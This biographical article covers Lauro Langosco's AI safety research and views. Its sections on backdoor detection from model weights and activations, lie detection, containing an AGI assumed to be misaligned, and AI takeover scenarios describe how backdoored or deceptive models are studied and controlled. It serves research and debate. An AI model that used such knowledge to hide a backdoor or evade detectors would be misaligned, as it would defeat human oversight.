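Labelling a network "clean" or "backdoored" reveals little about how it works. The 2024 follow-up, "Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability", had the broader aim of automating interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, most of which depends on slow human analysis. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* credits Langosco and colleagues with using meta-models both to detect backdoors in image networks and to generate code in RASP, a programming language in which every program has an equivalent transformer.

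*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), the master's thesis that Langosco supervised with Bradley and Krueger, describes how the code generation can work. An existing compiler, Tracr, turns a RASP program into a transformer that carries it out exactly. Baker generated hundreds of thousands of random programs, compiled them, and trained a meta-model to predict each program from its transformer's parameters. The meta-model correctly predicted up to 73% of the tokens, the individual symbols of a program. This is far from recovering whole programs. If errors were independent, it would get a ten-token program entirely right about 4% of the time.

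Compiled transformers also differ greatly from ordinary ones, because most of their parameters are zero and each piece of information has its own place. Baker therefore made two more realistic collections. In one, a learned compression packed the information more densely. In the other, new transformers learned all their parameters by imitating each block of a compiled one. Even these transformers are more constrained than ordinary ones, which are not trained to imitate a compiled model and have no known correct program to check an answer against.

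Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, built on the follow-up but changed the input. They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about another model's activations, the values that model computes internally while processing a particular text. After training only on questions about sentiment, the first model detected lies with about 75% accuracy. Activations are useful for finding out what a model is currently doing, but less useful for finding a backdoor, which may leave no sign until the trigger appears.

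### Reading language models' weights in 2026

More recent work has returned to the parameters, or weights, this time in language models rather than image classifiers. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that people share online to customize a large model. For each of four weight matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics, such as how far a single direction dominates the change, and gave the 20 numbers to a simple classifier rather than a meta-model in Langosco's sense. The classifier sorted all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three models with two to three billion parameters. But like the 99% figure from 2023, this result concerns familiar attacks, because the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the adapters used to calibrate the classifier.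 The researchers also assumed that an attacker would not try to evade the classifier.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer questions in English about the weights of tiny transformers. To feed the weights in, they split each matrix into rows, converted each row into a vector of the size the language model uses for a token, and added a label for the matrix it came from. The training set contained about 4,400 transformers with harmless defects and none with backdoors.

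On 100 new transformers, half of them with backdoors, the detector scored 0.93 for a standard attack. This score is the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four kinds of attack, including two designed to leave fainter traces, the score was 0.81. The strongest hand-made statistic did slightly better on the standard attack but fell below 0.5 on one of the fainter ones. Kabra and colleagues have firmer evidence than the 2023 paper that such a detector can work on attacks it has never seen. But their transformers have only about 2,000 parameters, and at the setting that catches 94% of standard backdoors, the detector also flags a fifth of clean networks. Feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

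The problem remains open for language models of realistic size. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

### Joint papers

Langosco also contributed to three large collaborations on AI risks, though the author lists do not show which parts Langosco wrote. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023), led by Alan Chan, concerns systems that act with growing autonomy. It has 22 authors, including Langosco, according to the page *David Krueger* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023) examines the common method of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. Mila lists Langosco among its roughly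 30 authors, along with Davies, Krueger and Jacob Pfau from the goal misgeneralization project. The third paper, "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" (2024), is listed in the bibliography *Lauro Langosco di Langosco*.

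## Grantmaking, public views and later roles

While at Cambridge, Langosco helped decide which AI risk research received funding. Since at least 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund had been experimenting with guest managers, who assess grants temporarily under close supervision. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021), Evan Hubinger, whose ideas inspired the work on goal misgeneralization, was a guest manager that year. In the same round, the fund granted up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at Krueger's new lab.

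Langosco was a guest manager at the fund by April 2023. That August, Linch and calebp (2023) wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund had taken on Langosco in recent months, mainly to assess technical alignment grants. They described Langosco's own research as demonstrating alignment failures, forecasting AI capabilities and finding scalable ways to oversee AI systems. Langosco also co-wrote the fund's report on the eleven months to March 2024. There is no public end date for the role.

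### What the fund paid for

The fund made about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, mostly to individuals and small projects working on risks from AI and pandemics. Money was tight when Langosco arrived. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022, had replaced its guaranteed support with an offer to match other donations. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications in that period, about 19%, and paid out $5.4 million. The fund's standards were strictest around September 2023.

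The grants ranged from $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, to $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent processors. Clymer's project, which was close to Langosco's research, tested whether reward models that learn to judge instruction-following on some tasks can still judge it on very different ones. They could not do so reliably, and favoured answers that sounded like typical internet text, another case of a proxy replacing the intended goal. Zhang and colleagues do not say which manager assessed Clymer's application.

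Langosco answered public questions on 6 September 2023 in Linch, calebp and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023). One person asked how much extra funding in 2028 would be worth as much as one more full-time safety researcher starting in 2023. Langosco's "wild guess" was $500,000 to $10 million, with 90% confidence. Daniel Eth, another guest manager, worked out a figure for a researcher only just worth funding, who costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that every year forever is equivalent to paying $1 million at once, which grows to $1.6 million over five years. Eth thought a fair number of researchers might be worth ten times as much, so Langosco's wide range is reasonable.

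Another question was about grants for junior researchers in AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. Langosco was willing to fund promising projects but did not see much "low-hanging fruit" in the field. Lawrence Chan, who had joined the fund at about the same time, had said the day before that well-planned governance projects were among the applications the fund needed more of.

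Langosco later commented that AI was a more probable existential risk than the others, in a comment listed without a date in *All of Lauro Langosco's Comments + Replies*. Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that everyone there probably agreed, and that nobody had objected to a recent decision to reserve nearly all of the fund's limited money for alignment. EA Funds, its parent organization, has since replaced the fund with a Transformative AI Fund, according to the announcement *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

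### Uncertainty as a reason for pessimism

Langosco's longest published argument about AI risk is *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (5 June 2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Many people who predict that AGI will lead to human extinction or an AI takeover are told that nobody can forecast a new technology with such confidence. Langosco (2023) argued that this reply often gets the effect of uncertainty backwards.

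The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of undertaking. Aviation is a "default-success" case: planes usually land safely, and a crash takes several failures at once. A new computer program is a "default-failure" case. It usually crashes on the first run, and fixing one bug doesn't help if the next one still crashes it. In a default-failure case, ignorance is a reason to worry. If security engineers think a company's system is insecure and then learn that they have misunderstood it, they should not feel safer. Langosco placed AGI in the default-failure category because it is both a first attempt and a contest with a possibly competent adversary.

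Langosco was unsure what abilities the first AI to surpass human scientists would have, and found this discouraging because a safety plan would probably fail if it assumed particular abilities. Langosco was also unsure whether governments would restrict large training runs, but found some hope in this, because the alternative was being certain that they would do nothing.

Langosco then sketched how someone might arrive at a 90% chance of catastrophe. This person starts at 99% because nearly every detailed scenario they can imagine ends in extinction. Their picture of the future is surely wrong somewhere, but most technical errors would make matters worse. A few surprises could help, such as strict regulation or unexpectedly fast progress in understanding networks. If the helpful surprises have a combined probability of about 10%, the estimate falls to 90%. Langosco said that the reasoning,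 but not the figures, resembled Langosco's own, and that Langosco's estimate was not above 90%.

The forum user titotal objected that catastrophe requires four steps: people build such systems, the systems rebel, they win, and they then kill or enslave everyone. To reach 90% overall, one needs about 97% confidence in each step, because 0.97⁴ is about 0.89. Langosco first replied that this works only if the steps are independent. This was wrong because titotal meant the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, and such probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the steps are independent. Langosco conceded this on 8 June.

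Of the four steps, Langosco was least sure of the first, that anyone would build far-superhuman AI within about 30 years. He thought people would almost certainly lose to such a system if it rebelled. But titotal thought the first step was the most likely of the four and an AI victory was vastly unlikely.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, raised a more serious objection to *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*. One pointed out that calling AGI a default-failure case already assumes the model that sceptics dispute. Another thought the post therefore failed as a defence of high estimates of AI risk. Langosco agreed that the post's arguments should not convince a sceptic on their own, and said the case for default failure had to be made elsewhere.

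This objection limits the argument considerably. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 90% if AGI is a default-failure problem and 2% if it is a default-success problem. Someone who gives each case an even chance should estimate 46%. Uncertainty about which kind of problem AGI is therefore moves a confident pessimist's estimate towards the middle, even if uncertainty within a default-failure problem does not. Langosco's argument still works against critics who call a high estimate overconfident without giving any reason to expect success.

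### An exercise for testing safety plans

Three days later, Langosco (2023) published a method for developing such reasons, *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*. Langosco wrote that scientists normally learn which ideas are promising by watching experiments fail, but AGI safety researchers were studying something that did not yet exist. As a substitute, Langosco suggested alternating between two roles. A builder writes down a plan for avoiding disaster, and a breaker then makes its weakest part more and more concrete until a critical flaw appears. If the flaw can be fixed, the builder revises the plan and the process starts again.

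Langosco's example begins with a proposal to build an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, instead of an agent that acts in the world. Under this proposal, the oracle would be valuable and would have no reason to turn against people, because it would have no aims of its own.

The breaker asks what happens if a rival company builds an agent six months later. That agent can cause the catastrophe anyway. The oracle may be perfectly safe, but the plan includes no explanation of how it would protect anyone.

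The builder then has the oracle's makers train it to answer questions such as whether a given research programme would have catastrophic consequences, and whether talking to a particular person would help to stop the programme. People can use its answers to identify a dangerous project and work out how to persuade those behind it.

Langosco stopped there, but the revised plan has two flaws. The first is the risk of goal misgeneralization. Nobody can train the oracle on examples of AI projects that ended in human extinction, so its most important answers would all be out-of-distribution. It might have learned to predict what experts would say about a project, which would match the truth in training but fail when the experts are wrong. The second flaw is that an oracle skilled at finding words that change people's minds is no longer obviously harmless.

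The rules are meant to keep people from treating the exercise as a formality. Builders should propose plans they think are more likely than not to work, regardless of what more experienced people believe, because finding a flaw in a plan they never believed in teaches them nothing. Breakers should look for one or two fatal flaws rather than list many far-fetched ones. Both should show their work to others, since anyone can design a system they can't break themselves. A plan that has grown to dozens of conditions should probably be abandoned.

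Langosco had run an earlier version of the exercise as a workshop, and acknowledged that Abram Demski had already described much the same exercise and that John Wentworth ran a similar one. No one has tested whether it improves people's judgement. Its main weakness is that it relies on the breaker's opinion instead of an experiment, so it will not reveal a blind spot that the whole group shares.

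### Containment, slowing down and a pause

An archive of Langosco's LessWrong comments gives no dates, but its newest-to-oldest order places several between June and September 2023. In one of them, Langosco wrote that it would be "much better" to simply avoid building AGI until about 2100, and outlined a three-part approach that assumed this was not possible.

One part is containment, in which developers would assume that their AGI is misaligned, make it only as capable as they can safely confine, and use it for research. Langosco guessed that this could make researchers two to ten times as productive, depending on the field, but was sceptical of a hundredfold gain. Another part is persuasion, which would use frightening demonstrations to win support for stopping or at least slowing AI development. The third is alignment research, which has to explain how a system's behaviour arises well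 enough to predict what it will do in new conditions or when it becomes more capable.

Contained systems would supply better demonstrations and speed up alignment research, which would make it safer to work with stronger systems. But the plan depends on persuasion, because without it people would use the extra productivity to build more powerful AI. Langosco thought that preventing this speed-up in AI development would be only a little easier than slowing it down.

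In another comment from the same months, Langosco went further and supported trying for an indefinite pause. Someone had suggested more modest measures, such as making the alignment field ten times larger or requiring companies to evaluate their models. Langosco replied that these would leave a big part of the problem unsolved, while an indefinite pause would solve it. Langosco thought a pause would be much harder to get, but worth attempting as long as the attempt did not badly damage more modest efforts, and did not expect that it would.

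In the June post, however, Langosco had thought it unlikely that any international ban or regulation would delay AGI by more than ten years. An older comment on the history of arms control cites a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which concluded that the political climate of 1945 and 1946 had doomed international control of nuclear weapons from the start. Langosco was more hopeful about the companies, writing in mid-2023 that people at OpenAI and other laboratories seemed receptive to evidence and that their safety plans would probably change a lot.

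### Evolution as an analogy

In 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate goal misgeneralization. Langosco defended the comparison in a comment written after September 2023, responding to a critic who objected that evolution produces something more like the settings of a learning process than a finished mind, since each brain learns during its own lifetime. Training adjusts the network itself, so a person's lifetime of learning may be the closer parallel.

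Langosco called this a nitpick and distinguished two uses of the analogy. One is to infer that because people do not pursue what evolution selected for, AI systems will not pursue what their training rewards. Langosco agreed that this argument is weak by itself. The other is to notice from evolution that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it, and then to stop thinking about evolution and examine AI training directly.

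The critic's point matters for the first use, where the conclusion depends on how similar the two processes are. It matters much less for the second use, which also supports a much weaker conclusion. The agents that ran past the coin are better evidence because they show the same gap between reward and goal in a trained network.

### Whether GPT-4 made alignment easier

Langosco's most detailed comments on language models, also from after September 2023, respond to Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett asked whether prominent figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, should now think alignment is easier than they had expected, given that OpenAI's GPT-4 followed instructions and respected moral limits fairly well.

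Barnett's argument was about specification, the task of writing down what people value in a form a machine can use. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values. An AI that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave reasonably honest judgements when asked. Developers therefore had something close to a function that takes an outcome and returns its value, and could in principle connect it to a system that acts. Barnett thought specifying human values was easier than MIRI seemed to have expected, but left open whether it is hard to make an AI adopt those values as its own.

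Langosco replied that the central problem had always been making an AI care about human values, and that a solution to "specification" that doesn't help with this solves a different problem. Langosco argued that developers could always have consulted a person with good moral judgement, so having a language model to consult changes little. Langosco also disputed the account of MIRI's past views, having found no passage in which MIRI said that GPT-4's combination of understanding and honesty would be hard to achieve.

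Unlike a person, a model can score millions of outputs during training, which gives Barnett a good answer to the point about consulting a person. But Langosco's best technical argument also applies to this use of models. Developers already use language models as reward models, and a system optimized too hard against one learns to produce gibberish that scores well. A function can therefore give sensible answers to ordinary questions and still be a poor target for a powerful optimizer. Langosco said a convincing result would be a simple formula that rates each possible action in each situation and leads to good outcomes for people when an AI always picks the highest-rated action.

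In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett found it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of trained models do, than that GPT-4 is only imitating moral concern. Barnett accepted that this does not show that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align, but still considered it significant evidence. Langosco's experiments are a reason for caution, since a misgeneralizing agent also behaves well in familiar conditions. However, they do not show how often misgeneralization occurs in language models, so they can't settle the disagreement.

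### Comments on AI companies' commitments

In the newest archived comments, Langosco wrote that AI companies have some responsibility to correct false beliefs about their commitments, though not to rebut every rumour. Langosco added that correcting them can be hard while companies are still negotiating the terms with government AI safety institutes. Langosco does not mention an employer in the archived comments.
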